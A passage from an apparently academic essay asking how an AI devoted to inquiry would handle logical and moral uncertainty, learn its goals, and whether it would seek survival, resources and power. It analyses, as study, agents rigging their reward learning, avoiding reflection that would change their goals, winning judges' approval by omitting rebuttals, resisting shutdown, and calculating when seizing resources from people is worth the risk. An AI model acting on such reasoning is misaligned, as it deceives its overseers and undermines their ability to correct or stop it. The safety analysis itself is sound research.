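In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a way to have such credences. Dutch book arguments for the laws of probability concern bets that lose money in every possible world. Hacking's idea was to include every world that the person hasn't yet ruled out, even if it is logically impossible. A student who hasn't worked out that a formula is a tautology can't see that a bet against it is bound to lose, so it isn't irrational for her to be unsure. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, extends the idea to arguments from accuracy and to updating. As the student reasons, she rules out more worlds and adjusts her credences much as she would after an observation.

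The method also covers necessary truths that aren't truths of logic, such as the fact that Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man. Someone who doesn't know this may not have ruled out a world in which Carmichael was a protégé of the activist Ella Baker and Ture wasn't, although no such world is possible.

Hacking argued that this does not excuse people who never bother to reason, because the theorem about free information applies to reasoning too. Suppose an exam awards 10 points for correctly judging whether a formula is a tautology and deducts 20 for a wrong answer. A student with credence 0.8 that the formula is a tautology can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points if she answers that it is. If she draws up a truth table first, she will get all 10. The table is therefore worth 6 points to her, and she should draw it up unless she could gain more by spending the time on another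 question. Pettigrew adds that an agent that could reason instantly and without effort should know every logical truth. Logical omniscience is then a reasonable standard only for such an agent.

The account works best when reasoning definitely rules something out, as a truth table does. Pettigrew doesn't try to settle what it takes to rule out a world, and philosophers often disagree about that. One of Pettigrew's examples is someone who learns by philosophical reflection that the law of excluded middle is true, so that for any claim, either it or its negation holds. But some logicians have rejected that law after years of reflection.

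I. J. Good had recognized the problem of logical omniscience by 1950. He held that probabilities can change through thought alone, and later called such probabilities "dynamic". For example, a chess program's probability that White will win can change as the program examines more moves, even though no piece has moved. If we measure information gain with dynamic probabilities, an agent can get credit for what it learns from a proof. The agent still needs a way to choose which calculations to do.

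Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald approached that problem by treating each computation as an act whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's eventual choice, minus a penalty for the time it takes. Suppose a chess program estimates that one move gives it a 60% chance of winning and another gives it 55%. Examining the second move further is equally likely to raise its estimate to 70% or lower it to 40%. The program would switch moves in the first case, gaining ten percentage points, and keep its original choice in the second, so the computation improves its choice by five points on average. Examining a third move that could never turn out best would gain nothing. Calculating these values also takes time, so Russell and Wefald used rough estimates, for instance by assuming that the program will move right after its next computation. An agent that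 wanted answers for their own sake could use expected accuracy instead of the chance of winning.

### A market in theorems

These proposals allow an agent to be unsure of a mathematical claim, but they give it little help in deciding how sure to be. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that assigns a credence to every claim in a formal language. They treat credences as prices in a market, where a share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, while a slow process keeps producing theorems. The prices are acceptable if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

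Suppose the market charged 50 cents for every claim of the form "the $n$th digit of pi is a 7", for very large $n$. A trader who sold one share of each would have to pay out a dollar on about one in ten, and so would make about 40 cents a share. The price has to approach 10 cents to prevent this, which corresponds to a credence of 10%, the sensible one for someone who has no quick way to calculate the digits.

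Garrabrant and colleagues prove from this one requirement that the credences become logically consistent in the limit and often reflect patterns long before proofs are found. The reasoner also learns to trust its future credences more than its present ones, which is roughly the attitude an agent needs for free information to be worth having. However, the algorithm is far too slow to use, its guarantees apply only in the long run, and it doesn't choose what to think about. Russell and Wefald's method does, but it needs reasonable estimates to start from, so the two are complementary.

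Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that logical induction assumes a formal theory, so it can't explain why an agent should trust that theory and doesn't extend easily beyond formal logic. This is a serious limitation for philosophy, because its market relies on a supply of theorems to eventually settle many of the bets, and philosophy has no such supply.

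### No proof checker for philosophy

A proof checker, such as Lean, tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Developers can reward an AI system for each proof the checker accepts. The system can't earn the reward with a bad proof unless the checker has a bug or someone has misstated the theorem.

Nobody has a comparable way to check philosophical answers. We could write a philosophical argument in a formal language and run a proof checker on it, but this would confirm only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Philosophers who dislike the conclusion will usually reject a premise.

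Even in mathematics, some questions are hard to settle by testing. The sentence "There is a largest whole number" is false, but it is true of every finite stretch of numbers, so an agent that checked longer and longer stretches would get the wrong answer every time. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable method can give every sentence of arithmetic a score that eventually approaches 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Traders in markets on such questions often predict whether someone will prove a sentence, rather than whether it is true.

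They propose that traders bet on a game instead. To defend "There is a largest whole number", one player names a number and an opponent names another, and the first player wins if hers is at least as large. She always loses to an opponent who adds one to her number. In their market, the price of a sentence approaches $1 if some computable strategy for defending it beats every computable opponent. But some true sentences have no such strategy. The game also has to end with a fact that someone can check, such as which of two numbers is larger, and an argument about whether pain is bad in itself may never reach such a fact.

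Some claims that we can't check directly still bear on claims that we can. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example that Bob committed a crime. We may never observe the crime, but whether he committed it affects how likely it is that evidence will turn up, or that office supplies will go missing if someone hires him. They suggest that markets might one day handle such claims, though they treat this as a much more ambitious problem. A philosophical theory of good explanation could also have checkable consequences, because scientists who followed it might make better predictions. It is harder to think of checkable consequences for the claim that pain is bad in itself.

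Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, contrasts philosophy with mathematics in his 2019 essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. One side can usually end a mathematical debate by producing a proof, whereas philosophers can keep answering each argument with a counterargument, and Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds would settle every question. He suggests that philosophy may be a very slow but very general way of solving problems, which people use when they have nothing faster. They have sometimes used it to develop faster methods, such as science and formal logic.

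Dai also compares philosophy to a kind of computer, described by Schmidhuber, that can edit its earlier output. Such a computer solves a problem if it eventually reaches the right answer and never changes it again. An observer can't tell when this has happened, because the computer might still change its answer. If philosophy works like this, an agent could have the goal of ending up with the right answer, but its developers would never know when to reward it for succeeding.

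Rosa argues that people shouldn't inquire into questions whose answers they can't possibly know. This norm would reduce the problem, and it is sensible for people who can tell which questions those are. But whether we could ever know if pain is bad in itself is another philosophical question, and it doesn't look easier to answer than the original one.

### Being certain and persuading the judges

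An agent can have a goal even if nobody can check whether it has achieved it. As with Tess and her date, a utility function can assign 1 to histories in which the agent ends up accepting the true answer and 0 to all others. The agent needs only its credences to choose between actions.

The difficulty is in training an agent to have this goal. The trainers don't know which answers are true, so they have to score them on something other than truth.

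Designers could reward an agent for resolving its own uncertainty, but the agent might then pursue certainty instead of resolving the question. Suppose it is evenly split between two answers and is rewarded for each bit of uncertainty it removes. A good argument that raises its credence in one answer to 0.8 removes about 0.28 bits, while making itself certain of either answer, true or false, removes a full bit. An ideal Bayesian couldn't make itself certain this way, because its credences depend only on its evidence, but a real system might become dogmatic, or learn to stop considering objections once it had a view.

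Alternatively, they could ask expert judges how much the agent's arguments had helped them. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) use a simple forecasting example in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* to show how this can go wrong. We can apply their numbers to a judge who has credence 0.1 in a philosophical claim. A persuasive argument would raise her credence to 0.4, but also hearing the best reply would bring it down to 0.2. The table gives the expected change in her logarithmic score, in bits, compared with hearing nothing.

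| What the judge hears | Change by her own estimate | Change by the estimate of someone who knows the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The argument alone | +0.45 | −0.07 |
| The argument and the reply | +0.06 | +0.06 |

An agent that wants a high rating will leave out the reply. The judge will be grateful, although she would have been better off hearing nothing.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting the judge consult further information about each argument before rating it, then further information about that, and so on, while remembering what she learns. In another of their examples, someone choosing between rice and legumes learns that raw legumes are toxic and that boiling removes the toxins. If she forgot about the boiling before choosing, she would settle for rice, which is less healthy than boiled legumes. Consulting further information should expose many one-sided arguments, but in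 practice the judge has to stop after a certain number of levels. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that their mechanism for training AI systems is still imperfect. If Dai is right, there may be no level at which it is safe to stop in philosophy.

Human philosophers face much the same problem when they judge each other, but they rarely optimize for their colleagues' approval as hard as a training process could.

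### When the question is what to want

Moral questions bring a further difficulty, because the answer may affect what the agent should be maximizing. Value uncertainty is uncertainty about what is worth wanting, as distinct from uncertainty about facts. The simplest way to model it is to give the agent credences in several theories of value and to weight each theory's utilities by its credence:

$$EV(a) = \sum_v P(v)\,U_v(a)$$

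Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that only happiness matters and 0.4 that honesty matters too. Telling a white lie is worth 2 if only happiness matters and −5 if honesty matters too, while telling the truth is worth 0 either way. The lie has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8, so the agent tells the truth. If it could find out which theory was right, it would lie only if honesty didn't matter, and its expected value would be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. It would therefore give up anything worth less than 1.2 to settle the question.

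Suppose another agent wants only happiness, but there is a 40% chance that it would start caring about honesty if it thought about ethics. By its present values, lying now is worth 2. Thinking first is worth only 1.2, because the agent might then decide not to tell a useful lie, so it will refuse to think about ethics.

The two agents match the two descriptions of the moral inquirer who comes to value honesty. Either she learned more about her goal or her goal changed. Her usual behavior may fit both descriptions, but offering her a chance to reflect could show which is correct.

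The first agent's calculation depends on a common scale for the two theories. If we halve all of the second theory's numbers, the theory still ranks every act and gamble as before, but the lie is now worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 0.2, so the agent tells it. Neither theory determines which scale is right. London and Mohseni note that Isaac Levi's account of value uncertainty lets an agent consider every possible weighting of its values without settling on one. Such an agent can choose sensibly, but there may be no utility function that represents its choices.

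### Refining one's values

London and Mohseni suggest that agents are often unsure what they value because they describe their options too coarsely. In their model, an agent refines an act $A$ by noticing two ways of doing it and deciding how much it values each. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the utilities the agent will assign to the two versions, and $q$ the probability it will give the first version if it does $A$. The agent doesn't know these numbers in advance, but it has expectations about them.

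They assume that the agent's present valuation of the act equals the valuation it expects to have after reflection:

$$U_0(A) = E\big[q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2\big]$$

They also assume the agent thinks there is some chance that the two versions will differ in value. Their main theorem is that if $A$ is one of the agent's best options and refining it takes no time or effort, the agent should expect to do strictly better by refining first.

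For example, suppose a donor's best option is to fund life-extending treatments, to which she assigns utility 6. Some treatments add years in good health and others add years in poor health, and she hasn't considered whether she values both equally. She thinks reflection is equally likely to leave both kinds of treatment at 6 or to put one at 10 and the other at 2. If her donation is equally likely to fund either kind, the average is 6 in both cases, so the first assumption holds. If she donates now, she expects 6. If she reflects first and then picks the better kind, she expects 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.

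The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is never smaller than a weighted average of them, and is greater if they differ and both have some weight. The donor must also be able to choose between the two kinds of treatment once she has distinguished them, and much of her gain comes from this choice. Even if she had always known how much she valued each kind, she would gain by realizing that she could pay for only the better one.

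Refinement can also resolve a conflict between values without anyone weighing them against each other. A person torn between honesty and kindness may think of a way to break bad news that is both more honest and kinder than her other options. London and Mohseni prove that this has a positive probability, but they assume that the agent already gives some probability to such discoveries, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Their result about bargaining is more interesting. An arborist and a baker are fighting over a rare orange until they realize that one mainly wants the seeds and the other the rind. If they divide it that way, each can have all of the part they care about instead of half.

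The argument depends mostly on the assumption that present valuations match expected later ones. This is reasonable for the donor, who sees her later valuations as a clearer version of her present ones. It fails for the agent that wants only happiness and expects that thinking about ethics would make it care about honesty. London and Mohseni don't claim to cover such cases. They model agents who make their existing commitments more precise, rather than agents who acquire new preferences.

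They conclude that agents should treat their utility functions as provisional hypotheses and refine them before maximizing. I think this describes moral inquiry better than maximizing a settled function does. But such an inquirer is harder to predict, because an observer who knows her initial utility function also needs to know how she is likely to refine it.

### Choosing what to learn

An agent that learns its goal while pursuing it may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one of her parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent's answer becomes her goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so she can expect a reward of 10 if her goal is to be a banker and 1 if it is to be a doctor.

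Suppose she already knows that her mother would say "banker" and her father would say "doctor". She will ask her mother, because she scores 10 that way. She will do so even if asking her mother lowers her reward by 1 whichever career is right, since 9 is still more than the 1 she would score by asking her father. She knowingly gives up a point that she would want on either answer to get the easier goal.

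Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choices can change the goal that it should expect to end up with. Let $h$ be a complete history of what the agent does and observes, $\pi$ its policy and $R$ a possible reward function. A process is unriggable only if the average reward function

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every policy. (The condition also has to hold at every later point in the process.) This is similar to London and Mohseni's assumption about reflection. If an agent's present valuations match the ones it expects to have after any inquiry it could choose, it can't pick an inquiry that will raise them on average.

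Riggable agents may also avoid learning. In a small simulated version of the example, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor". Until it asks, however, it counts each career as half right, so it scores itself 4.9 for going straight for the banker's money. Judged by the parents' answer, it scores −0.1. An agent that acted on the answer it knew it would get could have scored 0.9.

Unriggability doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win. Whether or not it swaps, it has an even chance of wanting White to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because it is much easier to lose at chess on purpose than to win.

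A stronger condition, uninfluenceability, rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if the right goal, or how likely each goal is to be right, depends only on facts the agent can't affect, and everything the agent learns is only evidence about those facts. Whether the child's case meets this condition depends on what she believes about her parents.

| What the child believes | Riggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
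|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree, and either career is equally likely | No | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | No | No |
| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | Yes | No |

In the middle case she can't steer the expected answer, but if her parents would give different answers, her goal depends on which one she happens to ask. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also show how to make any process uninfluenceable by basing the goal on what would have happened under a fixed policy. For example, an agent told to maximize whatever reward function someone writes down an hour from now could write one itself. If it is told instead to maximize the reward function people would have written if they had never turned it on, writing its own achieves nothing.

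The drawback is that people have to work out most of the process beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, which also affects whether an agent will accept correction.

For an agent trying to find out what is good, the condition would hold if moral facts were independent of the agent's actions. If the good is instead whatever the agent would accept after reflection, its reading and conversations can change the answer, so it has a reason to choose the books that will leave it with the goal that is easiest to achieve. Its developers could prevent this by choosing a course of reflection in advance and defining the good as whatever that course would lead to. To choose well, they would need to know how to do moral philosophy, which is one of the things they might have hoped to learn from the agent.

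## Would an AI devoted to inquiry seek survival, resources and power?

Almost every inquiry requires resources. An astronomer needs a telescope, computers to process what it records, and years of uninterrupted access to both. An AI that wanted only to know things would have similar needs, so it could have reasons to acquire equipment and protect itself even if it valued neither for its own sake. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, recall an extreme case imagined by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, in which an agent whose task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, turns the planet and everyone on it into computers.

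### Means to knowledge

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that all advanced AI systems are likely to have certain "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom develops the idea but avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people fill out tax returns without any urge to do so, because they would otherwise have trouble getting other things they want. Bostrom lists five means that help with almost any final goal: surviving, keeping the same final goals, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources.

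All five of the instrumental goals Bostrom lists (self-preservation, keeping its final goal unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources) would help an inquirer. An agent can't run tomorrow's experiment if it no longer exists, and it won't want to if someone has replaced its goal. Better technology would give it better instruments, such as particle colliders. Better thinking matters even more to an inquirer than to most agents, because Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own, but an agent that wants to understand something itself can't leave the understanding to an expert.

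Bostrom's example of an AI that would keep seeking resources is one that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. There are always more decimals, so it can always use another computer. Bostrom thinks more modest goals can have the same effect. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build defenses and computers to help it plan, and if it could make probes that copied themselves, it would only have to build the first one. Even an agent with a single closed question could keep acquiring equipment to check its answer again, as long as checking used up nothing it cared about. But an agent may do better to use what it has if it has no easy way to gather more, or if rivals already own everything within reach.

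Bostrom defines these means as things that raise the chance of the final goal being realized. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that such arguments need an account of what it is to promote a goal. This matters for open-ended inquiry because no state of the world counts as having finished understanding the universe, so a telescope can't make that state more likely. We have to say instead that the telescope raises the amount the agent can expect to understand, which requires a measure of understanding, such as bits.

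### Whether to build first

Suppose an agent learns one bit per period. It can also stop learning for two periods to build an instrument that doubles its rate from then on. Over ten periods, it learns 10 bits if it never builds the instrument. If it builds first, it learns 2 bits in each of the remaining eight periods, or 16 in total. Over three periods, building leaves one period for learning, so the agent learns 2 bits instead of 3. Over four periods, it learns 4 bits either way.

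If it can double its rate repeatedly, $k$ doublings over $T$ periods yield $2^k(T-2k)$ bits.

| Number of doublings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three periods | 3 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Ten periods | 10 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Ten periods, only five bits to learn | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The agent should spend at least six periods building if it has ten, and at least 96 if it has a hundred. In the second case, anyone watching would think it wanted machinery and had no interest in learning.

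An agent with only five bits to learn gains nothing by building more equipment. If it builds once, it finishes half a period sooner but gets each bit half a period later on average. With 1,000 bits to learn in a hundred periods, four doublings are enough. How much equipment an inquirer wants therefore depends on how much it thinks there is to find out. An agent with 4 bits of uncertainty and one with infinite uncertainty may consider the same hypotheses possible, but only the second could always use more equipment.

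Impatience has a similar effect to a short horizon. Suppose the agent can keep learning forever but gives each period less weight than the one before. Building once is worthwhile only if each period has more than about 71% of the weight of the previous one, because above that level a two-period delay cuts the value by less than half.

Having inquiry as a goal therefore doesn't determine how many resources an AI will seek. A developer who wanted an inquiring AI to seek few resources could give it a short time horizon or a question with a finite answer, although neither would suit an AI meant to understand the universe.

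### Staying intact

Ring and Orseau study survival by letting the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. The agent in effect dies if it becomes a program that no longer pursues its goal. They compare their four agents with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its program is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

Their reward seeker can use the delusion box to give itself the maximum reward for as long as it remains itself. They argue that, under certain conditions, its best policy is therefore exactly the survival agent's. The knowledge seeker also has to protect its program, because a damaged agent would choose its experiments badly. But Ring and Orseau argue that it can't be reduced to a survival agent, since it could be perfectly intact and learn nothing. (Strictly, their argument is about a simpler relative that gets a utility of 1 whenever its prediction is wrong.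 That agent has to be intact to be surprised, but being intact isn't enough.)

The two agents therefore treat danger differently. In one of Ring and Orseau's examples, an act deletes the survival agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent is confident enough that the act does this, it never tries it again, so it won't find out if the act later becomes harmless. A knowledge seeker would have a reason to try again. Ring and Orseau say only that the threat of death makes the knowledge seeker "somewhat more timorous".

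An AI devoted to inquiry might protect itself only when doing so would let it learn more. Suppose an agent learns one bit per period but has a 10% risk of being destroyed at the start of each. Over ten periods, it can expect to learn about 5.9 bits. If it spends the first two building a shelter that removes the risk afterward, it has an 81% chance of surviving to use it and can expect about 6.5 bits. Over three periods, it can expect 2.4 bits without a shelter and 0.8 with one, so it shouldn't build one. An agent whose goal was survival would build the shelter even with only three periods if that gave it slightly more time, and would stay inside whether or not there was anything to learn there.

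Ring and Orseau's agent cares about its own future knowledge. An agent that wanted questions answered, no matter by whom, might have much less reason to survive, because a successor could continue the work. Bostrom makes a related point about software agents. Because they can copy themselves and move between machines, keeping one particular body or program running may matter less to them than ensuring that something with their goals continues.

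### What the theorems on power prove

The arguments so far concern one goal at a time. Turner and colleagues set out to prove that power helps with most goals. In their model, the world has a finite number of states, each state gives a reward, and the agent always acts optimally. They define the power of a state $s$ as how well an agent starting there could do on average over many possible reward functions $R$:

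$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest total reward the agent can get from $s$ onward, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. They subtract the reward for $s$ itself because the agent did not choose to start there.

For example, suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so it gets 1/2 per step on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets 2/3 on average, and one that can choose among nine gets 9/10.

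To show what holds for most goals, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward. In their main example, the agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is being shut down. Unless there are ties, shutdown has the highest reward of the four in only a quarter of the shuffles, whatever the rewards are. Turner and colleagues first proved that avoiding shutdown maximizes the average reward per step for at least half of the shuffles, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three-quarters. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents that care about the distant future tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

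Tarsney drops the assumption about rewards and considers an agent that maximizes the expected value of any utility function over a finite set of outcomes. The function is unknown, and no outcome is favored in advance. One position gives the agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries over outcomes and some additional ones. Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Survival usually gives an agent more power, because a living agent can do nothing and get roughly what it would get if it were dead. Free information does too, since an agent can always ignore it.

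But many positions can't be ranked this way. Suppose a project has four possible results. In one position, the agent can rule out any one result, which leaves the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one result to 1/2, which leaves each of the others at 1/6. An inquirer who would be happy with any result except one gets a utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An inquirer who wants one particular result gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Tarsney proves that, because of cases like this, no complete ranking of positions can predict what an agent will choose when we know nothing about its goals.

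### Does an inquirer fit the theorems?

Turner and colleagues' agent sees which state it is in and acts optimally given how the world works, so it has nothing to find out about either. They expect their main conclusions to extend to agents that see only part of the world, but they leave that for later work. The agent's reward also depends only on its current state, while an inquirer gets less from a state each time it returns. The state could include everything the agent knows, but then the number of states might no longer be finite. Tarsney's model has weaker assumptions, but an open-ended inquirer may have no finite list of outcomes, and it may have gaps in its preferences that keep it from maximizing anything.

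A more basic difference is that these theorems concern agents whose goals we don't know. If we know that an agent wants information, we don't need to average over goals. An agent that has been shut down learns nothing, so an agent that wants to learn more itself has a reason to avoid shutdown as long as it expects to learn something. This argument is simpler than the theorems, and it is also more reliable for this one goal. (Turner and colleagues mention in passing that avoiding death in Atari games helps an agent satisfy its curiosity as well as finish the game.)

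The same difference weakens some of the objections to the theorems. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal. Either we can make most agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that its states are all much alike, in which case counting states doesn't predict much. A knowledge seeker would stay out of Dreamland because it would soon have nothing left to learn there.

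Thorstad also objects that shuffled goals needn't be goals an agent could easily have had. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would prefer robbery if we swapped the two numbers. If we add blackmail and murder to the person's options, most ways of shuffling the values favor a crime, but this doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. This is a good objection to predicting how trained systems will behave from the share of shuffled goals that favor a behavior, but it doesn't affect an argument that starts from a goal the agent is known to have.

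### Wanting power and going after it

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that whether an agent should pursue power depends on what it would have to give up and how likely it is to fail, a problem that does affect inquirers. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many goals, but becoming one would take time that Gallow values more than the money. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could gain power without giving up much. Gallow answers that we can't know how much an agent would be giving up without knowing what it wants, and that an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi might not want to take time off from calculating.

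Whether the AI would seek more resources depends on its goal. If the goal is to have as many digits as possible by some distant date, it should stop calculating and build computers, like the agent in the toy case. If it values the calculating itself, it loses something whenever it builds instead, and it might never stop to build. An agent that values knowledge could therefore have a very different attitude to power from one that values the activity of inquiry.

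The choice also depends on risk. Suppose the agent has ten periods and can get the better instrument only by taking it from people who might destroy the agent for trying, in which case it would learn nothing. Taking the instrument yields 16 bits if the attempt succeeds, and leaving it alone yields 10, so the agent should try only if its chance of being destroyed is below 37.5%. With five periods, the limit falls to about 17%. If people were likely to lend the instrument, the agent would do better to ask for it.

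Gallow also examines what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were chosen at random, and finds that it is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires, and acts that lead to more choices later. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, in contrast, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.) Gallow doesn't find a general tendency to seek survival, resources or better cognition.

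An action can give an agent more choices later while putting its survival at risk. Suppose an agent can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and if it survives, it can choose again, for up to ten rounds. It has eleven possible plans, because it can stop before any of the ten rounds or play them all. Ten of those plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent equally likely to adopt any of the eleven will probably start by playing.

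Gallow's first tendency, to prefer acts that leave less to chance, doesn't apply to inquirers. An inquirer learns nothing from an experiment whose result it can already predict, so it often has a reason to prefer acts that leave more to chance.

Even if an agent pursues power, it may not pursue very much. Thorstad calls the claim that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", and thinks it needs a much stronger argument than the claim that they would seek some power. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and about fairness. This comparison isn't reassuring about an agent whose only final goal was knowledge, because it would have no such values to restrain it.

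There is more reason for reassurance if the inquirer also has other goals. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood what people would want, but an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do if it had the opportunity.

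One agent can have more power without another having less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings just by making a suggestion, so each has complete power over the pizza. Knowledge is similar in that two agents can know the same theorem without either having less of it. But they can't both use all of the electricity, so inquirers may still have to compete for the resources they need. Whether an inquirer would spare the people it competed with also depends on what it could learn from them.

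### When curiosity is fatal

Besides protecting itself too well, an inquirer could get itself destroyed. Cohen and colleagues, who also designed the agent Inq, prove that this happens to an agent guaranteed to be strongly asymptotically optimal in every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Strong asymptotic optimality requires only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from the situation it is then in.

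Cohen and colleagues' theorem relies on the No Heaven Assumption, that no course of action brings nearly the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call an agent that can't destroy itself "incapacitated", because any capable agent in the real world has ways to do so. Mental hospitals take even pens away from some patients for this reason.

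The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it can always reach a lever but pulls it only seven times in its whole life. It can't rule out an environment that is identical to the real one until an eighth pull, which would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent would observe the same things in both environments, so it would act the same way in both and never get that reward, which would violate the guarantee. It therefore has to pull the lever infinitely often. If each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 pulls and less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving 1,000.

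The assumption is needed because an agent that already got nearly the maximum reward could ignore the lever without losing much. But Cohen and colleagues note that the result holds even without the assumption for every known agent with the guarantee. They also prove a slightly weaker version for agents that only have to do well on average over time. Being destroyed doesn't violate the guarantee, because an agent in a trap where it can get no reward is still doing as well as it can.

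AIXI doesn't have this guarantee, and it may stop exploring. In a simplified example, an agent can take a steady reward of 0.5 per step or try a door. The door gives no reward until some unknown step and 1 per step afterward, and there is a 50% chance that it will never give any. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, trying the door once at the start is worth about 0.59, so the agent should try it. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the door will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so it never goes back, even if the door would have given a reward at step 101. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never safely find out.

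### Would this happen to a knowledge seeker?

These agents maximize reward and explore only because they might find more of it, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to an agent that wants knowledge for its own sake. A knowledge seeker can refuse a dangerous experiment if running it would take away too many chances to learn.

Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of destroying the agent and otherwise teaches it one bit. If the agent can also learn 50 bits safely, running the experiment first would give it 0.9 × 51 = 45.9 bits on average, fewer than the 50 it could learn without the experiment, so it should wait. Once it has learned those 50 bits, running the experiment would give it another 0.9 bits on average and refusing would give it none, so it should go ahead. Such an agent puts off dangerous experiments until it runs out of safe questions, so it would never run them if the safe questions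 were endless.

This assumes that the agent's utility counts every bit it ever gains, even bits it doesn't survive to remember. If the agent instead wants to know as much as possible at some distant date, destruction would also erase everything it had already learned, so it would refuse the experiment for good once it knew more than nine bits. Two goals that most people would describe as "learning as much as possible" therefore lead to opposite choices about the same experiment.

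### Exploring through a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a human. At each step, Mentee either takes the action it expects to bring the most reward or lets the mentor choose. It is more likely to let the mentor choose when it expects to learn more about the world or the mentor's behavior by doing so.

The probability that Mentee defers to the mentor approaches zero, as does the probability that Inq explores. If Mentee gives little weight to the very distant future, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. It can also do better, because it doesn't have to imitate the mentor.

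Mentee was tested in a grid maze similar to Aslanides and colleagues', but with added traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward on average than its mentor and than three agents that explored for themselves, including Inq. Those three agents kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor choose its action on only about 7% of steps.

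Mentee's exploration is safe only if its mentor is. Even then, it can fall into a trap while pursuing reward if it generalizes badly from what it has seen. The approach is also harder to use for open-ended inquiry than for collecting rewards in a maze, because nobody can yet show an AI which experiments are safe in a field that doesn't exist. In an existing field such as surgery, an expert can show it how to explore a new operation without killing the patient.

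## Would an AI that wanted to understand the universe protect humanity?

Elon Musk thinks an AI that wanted to understand the universe would protect humanity, because people are worth studying. When he launched the company xAI in 2023, the goal stated on its website was "to understand the true nature of the universe", Dezeen reported. Musk presented this goal as a safety measure. He said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because a superintelligence would find humanity more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*). He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

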